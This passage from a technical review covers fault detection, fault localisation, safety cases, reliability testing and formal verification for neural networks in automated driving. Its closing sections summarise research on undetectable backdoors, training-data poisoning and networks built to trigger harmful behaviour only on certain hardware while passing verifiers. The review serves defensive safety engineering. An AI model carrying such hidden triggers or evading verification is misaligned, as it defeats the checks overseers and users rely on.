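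This is good evidence that activations can be used to distinguish some causes, but the experiment made the distinction fairly easy. Many of the injected flips targeted the three highest exponent bits of 32-bit numbers, which tend to produce enormous values when flipped. A defective chip that returns zeros would leave a different trace. The tree also has no category for learned faults, so it can't identify an ordinary image that the network gets wrong. About two-thirds of the test cases contained faults, whereas faults in operation are rare. If one inference in 10,000 were faulty, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce about 20 false alarms for every real fault.

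Other methods have a narrower scope. *EPSILON* (2025) compares each layer's statistics with those of a fault-free network and adjusts the alarm threshold to the layer's importance. The comparison can show where activations became abnormal, much as checksums can locate a corrupted entry in a matrix, but not whether a chip or an image caused the abnormality. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* tries to identify which attack method produced an adversarial image, so that a system could choose a specific countermeasure.

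### Tracing wrong answers to neurons

If the fault seems to lie in what the network learned, engineers may want to know which part of the network to correct. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) adapts a method for finding bugs in ordinary programs. The method runs the network on labelled test inputs and counts how often each neuron is active when the network's answer is right and when it is wrong. Because it needs many labelled inputs, it is suited to offline debugging rather than use in a moving vehicle.

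One of its measures of *suspiciousness* is

$$S = \frac{F}{F + R},$$

where F is the share of wrong answers for which the neuron is active, and R is the same share for right answers. Suppose a network gets 10 of 100 images wrong. A neuron that is active on 8 of those 10 images, and on 18 of the other 90, has F = 0.8, R = 0.2 and a suspiciousness of 0.8. A neuron that is equally active in both groups scores 0.5.

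This score measures correlation. If the network misses people in winter coats, a neuron that correctly detects coats will be active on most of the failures and get a high score. The fault may instead be that later layers never learned to associate coats with pedestrians.

Eniser and colleagues also alter correctly classified images to activate the suspicious neurons more strongly, which can make the network misclassify the images. This shows that the neurons can influence the answer, but not that they caused the original mistakes. Strongly activating other neurons might also disrupt the network, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of activating randomly chosen neurons.

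*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* examines chains of neurons across layers instead of single neurons. It reports a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. But a version of the path method that alters the test images in a simpler way reached only 60.61%. The detection rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how the images are altered, so it is weak evidence that the method found the right neurons.

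To test whether a suspected neuron caused the failures, engineers can switch it off or adjust its weights and run the failed images again. They can do the same with random neurons for comparison. If the errors remain, the neuron was probably not their cause. If the errors disappear and previously correct answers stay correct, the neuron is a plausible place for a repair, although the underlying fault may still be a gap in the training data that produced its weights.

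## From a detected fault to a safe response

Detecting a fault improves safety only if the system then does something safer than it would otherwise have done. Engineers choose that response by starting from the harm they want to avoid and working back to the monitor. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a useful example because it can cause harm both by failing to brake and by braking unnecessarily.

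### From a hazard to a requirement

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system built and tested in a driving simulator. Radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder then checks whether the detected figure resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full strength. Otherwise, it does not brake.

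The developers identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is very severe, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a "ghost" can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Their safety goal is that the car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Each half of the goal leads to its own requirements:

| Step | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
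|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | Brake *if* a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Brake *only if* a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement for the recognition software | Recognize the pedestrian whenever the time to collision is under 4 seconds | Reject false detections that don't resemble the training data |
| Measurable limit | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | At most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres |
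| Check during operation | None | Reconstruction error below a threshold |

SMIRK's monitor checks only objects that the network has already detected, so it can prevent ghost braking but can't find a pedestrian the network missed.

The last step, turning a measurable limit into a check during operation, is much easier for some systems than for others. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. A car that stopped for every obstacle a laser detected would be almost unusable, so it has to identify the obstacle. The camera image contains that information, but no limit on pixel values corresponds to "pedestrian". The monitor therefore has to check a substitute, such as the reconstruction error, and an image can pass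 that check even when the network's output is wrong.

### Which mistakes matter?

Engineers can narrow the problem by working out when a wrong answer would cause harm. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, simulated a braking system twice, once with a perfect image classifier and once with one that was always wrong. The classifier's answer affects safety only in situations that are safe in the first simulation and unsafe in the second.

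The tested system used radar up to 30 metres and the camera beyond that. At 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), failing to recognize a stationary car 40 metres ahead led to a collision, but the same mistake at 45 metres did not. One network failed to recognize a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the system used radar at that distance. The results help engineers decide where to concentrate their tests, but they apply only to this combination of radar, brakes and controller. The method also can't guarantee that its search finds every dangerous case.

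The danger of a misclassification also depends on which classes are confused. Ferreira and colleagues describe *classification failure mode effects analysis*, which rates each possible confusion by what the vehicle would do as a result. If a car brakes in the same way for pedestrians and cyclists, confusing the two is harmless, but mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow is dangerous because the car may not brake.

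A single missed detection rarely causes a crash. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many misses it would take when a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten laser scans a second, and a tracking program keeps a detected car on record until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In simulations, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five scans, could cause a crash in the worst case. The detector would therefore have to miss the car at least 14 times in an approach of at most 55 scans.

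If p is the chance of missing the car in one scan and the misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses is

$$\sum_{k=14}^{55}\binom{55}{k}p^k(1-p)^{55-k}.$$

The detector missed 5.2% of cars in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the team used upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%, which give crash probabilities of about 0.001% and 0.2% per approach. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about one crash in 10,000 approaches. The test set had only 67 crowded scenes, so their upper limit is high and they account for almost 90% of the estimated risk, even though their measured miss rate was lower. More test data could therefore reduce the estimate even if the detector stayed the same.

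The team also assumed a stopped car at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h, a car would meet 80 stopped cars an hour, so a bound of one crash in 10,000 encounters allows a crash about every 125 hours. This figure is deliberately pessimistic and is for a research system, but it shows how far a detector with a 5% miss rate is from an acceptable safety argument.

The weakest assumption is that misses in different scans are independent. Salay and colleagues point out that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every scan. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, the crash probability would be at least one in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound.

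### The time budget

Detection and reaction together also have to fit within the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time from when a fault appears to when it becomes hazardous.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is v²/2a = 13.9²/16, or about 12.1 metres. The other steps use up more of the distance:

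| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Record and process an image | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Wait for three frames at 30 frames per second | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Build up brake pressure | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| Brake to a standstill | 1.7 s | 12.1 m |

The total is about 17 metres, which leaves 3 metres, or 0.22 seconds, to deal with a fault. That is enough time to run the network again. There might just be enough to reload the weights first, if reloading and rerunning together took 0.2 seconds. There would not be enough to hand over to a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react, because the car would travel 21 metres in that time.

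The system can gain time by starting to build up brake pressure while it waits for the extra frames. But at 70 km/h the braking distance alone is almost 24 metres, so the car can't stop in time even with a perfect monitor. In simulated tests, SMIRK braked as early as it could in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h.

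Slower checks, such as hashing the weights once a minute, usually detect a fault too late to protect a pedestrian who is already in the road, but they limit how long the car drives with corrupted weights.

### The rate budget

For random hardware faults, engineers can estimate how often a dangerous fault goes undetected:

$$\text{undetected dangerous rate} = \text{fault rate} \times \text{harmful share} \times (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

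If a chip has 100 faults per billion hours, 5% of them are harmful and the monitor catches 99% of those, the rate of undetected harmful faults is 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 per billion hours. The ISO 26262 target for the strictest class is fewer than 10 per billion hours across all the hardware that could violate the safety goal.

Coverage here has to be the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches, not the share of wrong answers it catches. The range check that Turco and colleagues tested on permanent bit flips caught 17% of dangerous faults and 98.5% of wrong answers. Using these shares as coverage would give rates of 4.1 and 0.07, respectively.

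A detected fault can still cause harm if the response fails, so the risk formula in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* adds the share of faults the system fails to mitigate to the share it fails to detect. If the response fails in 5% of cases, the rate in the first example rises from 0.05 to 100 × 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.3.

Khlaaf objects to applying such methods to machine learning because the methods assume that parts fail at random, while software fails systematically, and a failure rate gives little information about the causes. This is a good reason not to treat a gap in the training data like a worn-out chip. But Salay and colleagues' probabilities describe how often a car meets situations that its detector can't handle, and this frequency is meaningful even if the detector always fails in the same way. It is hard to estimate for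 situations that nobody has thought of.

The two kinds of fault can also occur at vastly different rates. One crash in 125 hours is 8 million per billion hours, compared with 0.05 for the chip. The first figure is a pessimistic bound and the second is invented, but for a detector like this, better protection against bit flips would hardly change the total risk.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause of the fault:

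| Fault | Likely to help | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Transient error in a computation | Run the network again | Reload the weights |
| Corrupted weights | Reload a protected copy, then run the network again | Run the network again with the same weights |
| Defective chip | Switch to another processor | Reload the weights on the same chip |
| Serving software | Switch to an earlier version or a separate implementation | Run the same software on another chip |
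| Learned behaviour | Use another sensor, a different kind of network or a simpler controller | Run the network again or reload the weights |
| Unsuitable input | Use another sensor, slow down or hand over control | Run a second network on the same image |
| Deliberate tampering | Cut off the attacker's access, reload the weights and use an independent sensor | Reload the weights while the attacker still has access |

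With 0.22 seconds to spare, however, the car can't run the isolation procedure described earlier before it responds. It needs an immediate response that is safe for most causes, such as relying on an independent sensor. It can investigate the cause afterwards.

A system can respond to a detected fault by trying to get a better answer. Ferreira and colleagues list programs that remove haze or noise from an image, backup cameras, and sensors that examine a small area at higher resolution. The system can also give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it can't decide between "car" and "truck", which may be all the controller needs. None of these methods reliably helps with an object the network has no label for, since a sharper image doesn't add the missing label.

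The system can also switch to a simpler controller. Ferreira and colleagues describe a *neural simplex architecture*, in which a learned controller normally operates the system and a simpler, safe controller takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. For emergency braking, the simpler controller might use only radar and brake for any large object directly ahead. Engineers could verify its calculations of distance and speed, but it would brake for some harmless objects and might miss a pedestrian approaching from the side. Even a simple controller needs to know what is on the road, which Ferreira and colleagues consider the main obstacle to using this architecture in systems that rely on cameras.

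The car can also continue in a degraded mode. At 30 km/h, it travels about 7 metres during the steps in the time budget, instead of 17. Slowing down after the first signs of a fault therefore leaves more time for every later response.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that stopping completely, which is often treated as the safe state, may be dangerous on a motorway. It may also be dangerous on a railway crossing. Handing over to a person is dangerous when a fast reaction is needed. If a driver is already in control of the car, the best response to a lasting fault may be to switch off emergency braking and tell the driver. A driverless car instead needs a fallback that can bring it to a suitable place to stop. An attacker may exploit this fallback by triggering alarms to make the car stop.

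### Redundancy and shared causes

Several sensors can be combined in different ways. Suppose three independent sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians and each give a false detection in 0.1% of cases where there is no pedestrian:

| The car brakes if | Pedestrians missed | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors detect a pedestrian | 3.0% | 0.0000001% |
| At least two do | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
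| At least one does | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

Two out of three is usually a good compromise. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use it to explain the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their simplified example, a camera, a laser scanner and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Since no misses in 1,000 encounters doesn't prove that a sensor never fails, the team estimates the miss rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is

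$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011.$$

To show the same result by testing only the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. Testing the sensors separately therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

Nearly all of that saving depends on assuming that failures are independent. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause disables several parts at once. Suppose all three sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, perhaps because of heavy spray. The total failure probability is then about 0.00011, about ten times the estimate. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters includes such a case, so testing would probably miss the problem.

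Sensors that work in different ways reduce this risk but don't remove it. In the simulated deer collision described earlier, the camera and the laser scanner both missed the deer at close range. Parts that seem separate may also share a power supply, a clock or a copy of the weights.

Two networks that use the same camera and learned from the same photographs can miss the same pedestrians. When one network checks the other, the number of errors they share matters more than the accuracy of either. Suppose each network misses the pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 images. If their errors were independent, they would share about one miss, and the second network would catch 99% of the first one's misses. If they share 40 misses, it catches only 60%. Separate training doesn't guarantee independence, so engineers have to count shared errors on their own test data, especially in rare conditions.

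### When the monitor causes harm

The usual objection to monitors is that false alarms make a system unavailable, and the runway monitors described earlier wrongly rejected up to 31% of all images. False alarms are more serious in emergency braking, because if SMIRK's monitor wrongly rejects the detection of a pedestrian, the car doesn't brake.

The developers tested SMIRK on about 158,000 images within 80 metres, almost all of which showed a pedestrian:

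| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

Adding the monitor brought SMIRK's false detections within the limit, but SMIRK then missed 14 times as many pedestrians. According to the published counts, all 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres, and 92% involved adult men. The simulator has only eight pedestrian figures, so the cause may be a single figure that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. A similar weakness in a real car would put a group of people at greater risk, although the average miss rate would still look acceptable.

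With its monitor, SMIRK did not meet one of its written requirements, which is that in 99% of sequences of five images, the network may miss a pedestrian at most once. It missed more than that in 2.3% of sequences, compared with 0.13% without the monitor. SMIRK still passed the test because the test report applies a limit of 3% instead of the 1% in the written requirement. The developers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, since it missed only 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres and the limit is 7%.

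Whether the monitor is worth having depends on whether the car has a driver. A driver can often compensate when the system misses a pedestrian, but not when it brakes for something that isn't there. This is a reasonable argument for accepting more misses, but it doesn't apply to a driverless car.

The limit on ghost braking may also be too loose. If the radar reports an object on a collision course for a total of ten seconds in every hour of driving, the network checks 100 images an hour at ten images a second. One false detection per 1,000 images would then mean one every ten hours. Since SMIRK can brake after a single image, that would be far too often for a hazard that can kill. Drivers would also have good reason to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. Requiring three detections in a row would help if errors were independent, but a traffic cone that looks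 like a child in one image will probably look like a child in the next two.

SMIRK did better in the tests than this limit suggests. With the monitor, it rejected every cone, pyramid and other simple shape. Most of the remaining false detections came from children whose position the network had outlined inaccurately.

### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 26262 (current edition 2018), manufacturers identify hazards caused by malfunctions and rate them by severity, exposure and controllability. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. Werling and colleagues point out that the standard takes the intended function as given. If nobody specified that a car should slow down for potholes, the analysis will not cover potholes. The standard also calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which isn't possible for a perception system that will always make some mistakes.

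ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiencies. Under this standard, engineers should look for scenarios that trigger them, improve the function and keep monitoring it in the field. For highly automated cars, it suggests dividing an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, with more emphasis on data and tools. It is written for engineers who already have the component targets. The calculation by Salay and colleagues is an attempt to derive those targets.

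The gap matters less if a driver is in control. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system with a simple limit on how hard it can steer. Engineers can verify the limit without analysing the perception software, and the driver can correct the milder mistakes that remain. The engineers might then accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, a rate they can measure in road tests.

The division of a car into safety-related and other components may also need to change. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that when a system uses AI, components outside the safety classes, which need only ordinary quality management, can still contribute to hazards. One example might be a program that adjusts the brightness of camera images in a way that makes pedestrians harder to detect.

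In a 2024 concept paper on guidance for machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operational design domain, show that the training process and data are adequate, and monitor whether the system stays within that domain during operation.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a car will rarely hit a pedestrian because of a perception error. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a measurement can support each of them. The coverage of a range check, for example, is evidence for one of these smaller claims. That claim also needs evidence that the response to a detected fault works, but *Towards a Safety Case* assumes that the system can switch to a fallback or repeat the computation in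 time.

Salay and colleagues give each claim a numerical bound and add or multiply the bounds on the smaller claims to get the bound on the top claim. This shows which assumption contributes most to the risk, as with the crowded scenes. It also reduces the work after retraining, because the argument keeps its structure and engineers mainly have to remeasure the detector's miss rates. Engineers still need a claim about hazards that the analysis left out. They could base it on a US list of crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, but those crashes involved human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

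SMIRK's safety case consists of 34 documents and other items, including requirements, data, test results and a log of known errors. Its openness is a strength because anyone can find the monitor's problems in the tables. But the evidence comes from a simulator with no other traffic, where every object except the pedestrians is a simple shape. The developers warn against using the system in a real vehicle.

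A safety case can also become invalid after approval. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a system log any violation of its requirements during operation, and that engineers decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. For emergency braking, the log should include cases where the driver braked hard and the system did not, because the monitor can't report a pedestrian that the network never detected.

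## Can a deployed network be shown to be free of faults?

Most networks are known to give some wrong answers when they go into service, so engineers cannot simplify the safety case by proving that a network has no faults. They can instead try to prove that failures are rare enough, that no input in a defined set causes an error, or that nobody has tampered with the network.

### How much can testing prove?

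The formula for repeated tests of a defective chip, (1 − p)ⁿ, also shows the limit of what testing can prove about a whole system. If the system passes n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability per test is about 3/n, found by setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for p. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, of at most one failure per 1,000 tests.

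The same rule applies to hours of operation. The ISO 26262 target for random hardware faults is 10 per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. To show by testing alone that a whole system fails no more often than this, engineers would need 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate those hours in 300 days, but a test that large would amount to deploying the system.

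Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a flight system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. If ten copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average.

They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, removing bugs had reduced the failure probability from 98% per input to 0.08%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls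 to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a camera that delivers 30 images a second, especially if people have to label the images.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) similarly concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Some useful claims can still be supported. For example, supporting a claim that a lane-keeping system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours takes only 3,000 hours without a failure. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers should quantify reliability where they can, even though this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

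#### Adding prior evidence

The main reply to Butler and Finelli is that engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have experience with similar systems or evidence from the design process. Bayesian statistics combines such evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete *prior distribution*, a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

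*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³". It uses whichever prior distribution gives the most pessimistic result among all those that fit the statement (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 10⁻⁸. The most pessimistic prior puts θ exactly at 10⁻⁹ and the rest just above 10⁻⁸. After n hours without a failure, the confidence is

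$$\frac{\theta e^{-10^{-9}n}}{\theta e^{-10^{-9}n} + (1-\theta)e^{-10^{-8}n}}.$$

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 330 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |

The method therefore saves a lot of testing only if the assessor is already nearly convinced. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could make the testing of autonomous vehicles feasible. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to spread the testing out. A manufacturer first deploys a few vehicles and adds more as safe operation justifies greater confidence about the next period.

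Conservative methods can also use the assessor's confidence that a program contains no faults. Such confidence is reasonable for a short program that engineers have checked line by line. An assessor can't have it in a network known to misclassify 40 of 10,000 test images, unless the claim is about something other than misclassification, such as collisions of the whole vehicle.

#### Conditions that differ from the tests

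A failure rate measured in a test applies to the mix of situations in that test. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) shows how to adjust it for a different mix. Engineers divide the possible situations into regions, measure the failure rate in each, and weight these rates by how common each region will be in operation. If a network fails in 1% of daytime situations and 8% of night situations, a test with 20% night driving gives a failure rate of 2.4%. For a fleet that drives half the time at night, the predicted rate is 4.5%. The method requires tests in every region, and it can't account for differences that weren't used to define the regions.

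Language models make the problem harder because there are so many possible prompts. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier methods for estimating rare behaviour in these models gave no guarantee of accuracy. The paper proposes a method with such a guarantee, but bounding the probability of a behaviour does not rule it out.

### What a formal proof covers

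*Formal verification* can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The usual property is *local robustness*. Take an image x* with the label y, and let every pixel change by at most ε. The verifier tries to prove that the logit for y stays the highest:

$$z_y(x) > z_k(x) \quad \text{for all } k \neq y \text{ and all } x \text{ with } |x_j - x^*_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j.$$

The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, neither.

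A small example shows how most verifiers work. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the right answer's lead is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Each neuron can reach 1, so bounding them separately only shows that the lead is at least −0.5, which doesn't rule out a wrong answer. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0. On each side, one neuron is zero and the other is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5 and the network gives the right answer for every x in the range.

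A verifier may have to consider two cases for each neuron that can be either on or off. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method does so quickly for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which introduced an early verifier, showed that the general problem for ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, so a fast method for solving it would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

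A benchmark from the annual verification competition converts logical formulas with true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, with one network per formula and one input per variable. Part of each network evaluates the formula, and the rest excludes inputs other than 0 and 1. A permitted input can produce an output of at least 1 if and only if some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would therefore solve all such formulas quickly. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier to verify.

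#### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the same as in the previous year's competition. The problems for that network ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

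Networks with attention were far smaller. The two image classifiers of this type had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Phi, the language model from the bit-flip experiments, is about 50,000 times as large. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads verification over many GPUs, using techniques for splitting up large models. More hardware will help with memory, but the number of cases to check may double with each neuron, and added hardware can't keep up with that growth.

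Training networks to be verifiable can lower their accuracy, even when the networks are small. One set of verification problems uses six image classifiers trained to be robust. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained for pixel changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the right answer was stable under such changes for 66.0%. A version trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Across all six classifiers, about 5% of the verification attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

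#### What the proof omits

A local robustness proof covers only a specified kind of change within the neighbourhood of one image. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera turns by amounts such as 0.00025 degrees or moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Fog, a winter coat or a new kind of vehicle would be far outside such a neighbourhood. The proof also doesn't show that the label is right, since a network can give the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood.

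Proofs can be much more informative when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have five such inputs. Engineers can state which advice is acceptable over a whole range of situations, then verify that the networks give it. They can't do the same for camera images of pedestrians, because no complete specification of those images exists.

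The proof also assumes that the weights do not change. NNV, one of the competing tools, can verify some networks with slightly altered weights. This could cover small hardware errors, but not the enormous changes that a flipped exponent bit can cause.

#### From exact arithmetic to a real chip

Most proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a property correctly proved for the exact network can therefore be false for the deployed one.

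The cause is the dependence on precision and order described earlier. In 32-bit floating point, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the exact result, 1. An attacker can use such a sum to turn on harmful behaviour only on certain hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks that do this, and every verifier they tested failed to detect it. The attack needs no special input, so ordinary tests on the target machine should reveal a crude version of it, but tests on a different machine might not.

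The problem also arises without an attacker. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The following year, the organizers checked counterexamples in one set software version. This makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle borderline cases for other implementations.

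One solution is to verify the deployed calculation, including its rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) works in this direction. Verifying the deployed calculation is harder than verifying the network in exact arithmetic, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order each time and the proof has to hold for every order. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because it lets engineers bound the rounding error. Rounding will rarely change the answer of an ordinary network with a comfortable margin, so the difference between exact and deployed calculations matters most when the proof holds only narrowly or the supplier is untrustworthy.

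Verifiers can have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while the second-placed tool, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had no such errors. The organizers' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

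### Can a monitor learn to detect every unfamiliar input?

If a monitor could detect every unfamiliar input, engineers would only have to worry about the familiar ones. In 2022 Fang and colleagues studied whether an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if, as the algorithm receives more examples, its expected error approaches the lowest that its family of detectors can achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

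*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) continues this work. Let π be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and let R_in(h) and R_out(h) be the error rates of a detector h on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A necessary condition is

$$\inf_h \bigl[(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R_{\text{out}}(h)\bigr] = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where "inf" means the lowest achievable value. In other words, one detector has to match the best specialist on each group. This is impossible if the groups overlap. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, but if the same foggy image can belong to either group, no single detector avoids both errors.

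Even without overlap, for a finite set of possible inputs and one familiar class, the family must contain every way of dividing the inputs into accepted and rejected, except possibly the one that rejects everything. With ten possible inputs, that means at least 1,023 of the 1,024 divisions. The unfamiliar inputs could be anywhere, so any missing division might be the right one. A network of fixed size can't represent every division of all possible camera images.

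*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that detection works reasonably well in practice despite these pessimistic results. It distinguishes *uniform* learnability, where one number of examples must be enough for every case, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. This is an improvement, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies also doesn't know how many examples are enough.

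The theory doesn't apply to written rules about height, speed or location, because a monitor doesn't have to learn those.

### Can an inspection rule out tampering?

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a particular signal activates. A hash of the weights can show that nobody changed a network after delivery, but not that the supplier delivered it without a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that inspection can't always reveal whether a network contains one.

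Their first result is that a malicious supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a customer who can only send inputs and look at the answers has no efficient test to distinguish it from the original. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the secret key. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, but it doesn't depend on a particular signature scheme, so breaking one scheme wouldn't refute the result.

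The second result is stronger but covers fewer networks. For certain methods that train on randomly chosen features, a backdoor can remain undetectable even if the customer has all the weights and the training data. The supplier can follow the training procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. This result relies on a more specific assumption, that a problem related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve.

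*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to more kinds of model. Neither theorem implies that real backdoors are usually undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these cryptographic backdoors from those an attacker plants through the training data. An attacker who can only contribute some training examples has much less control than one who trains the whole network.

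#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that some functions can be calculated at one point from their values at other, random points.

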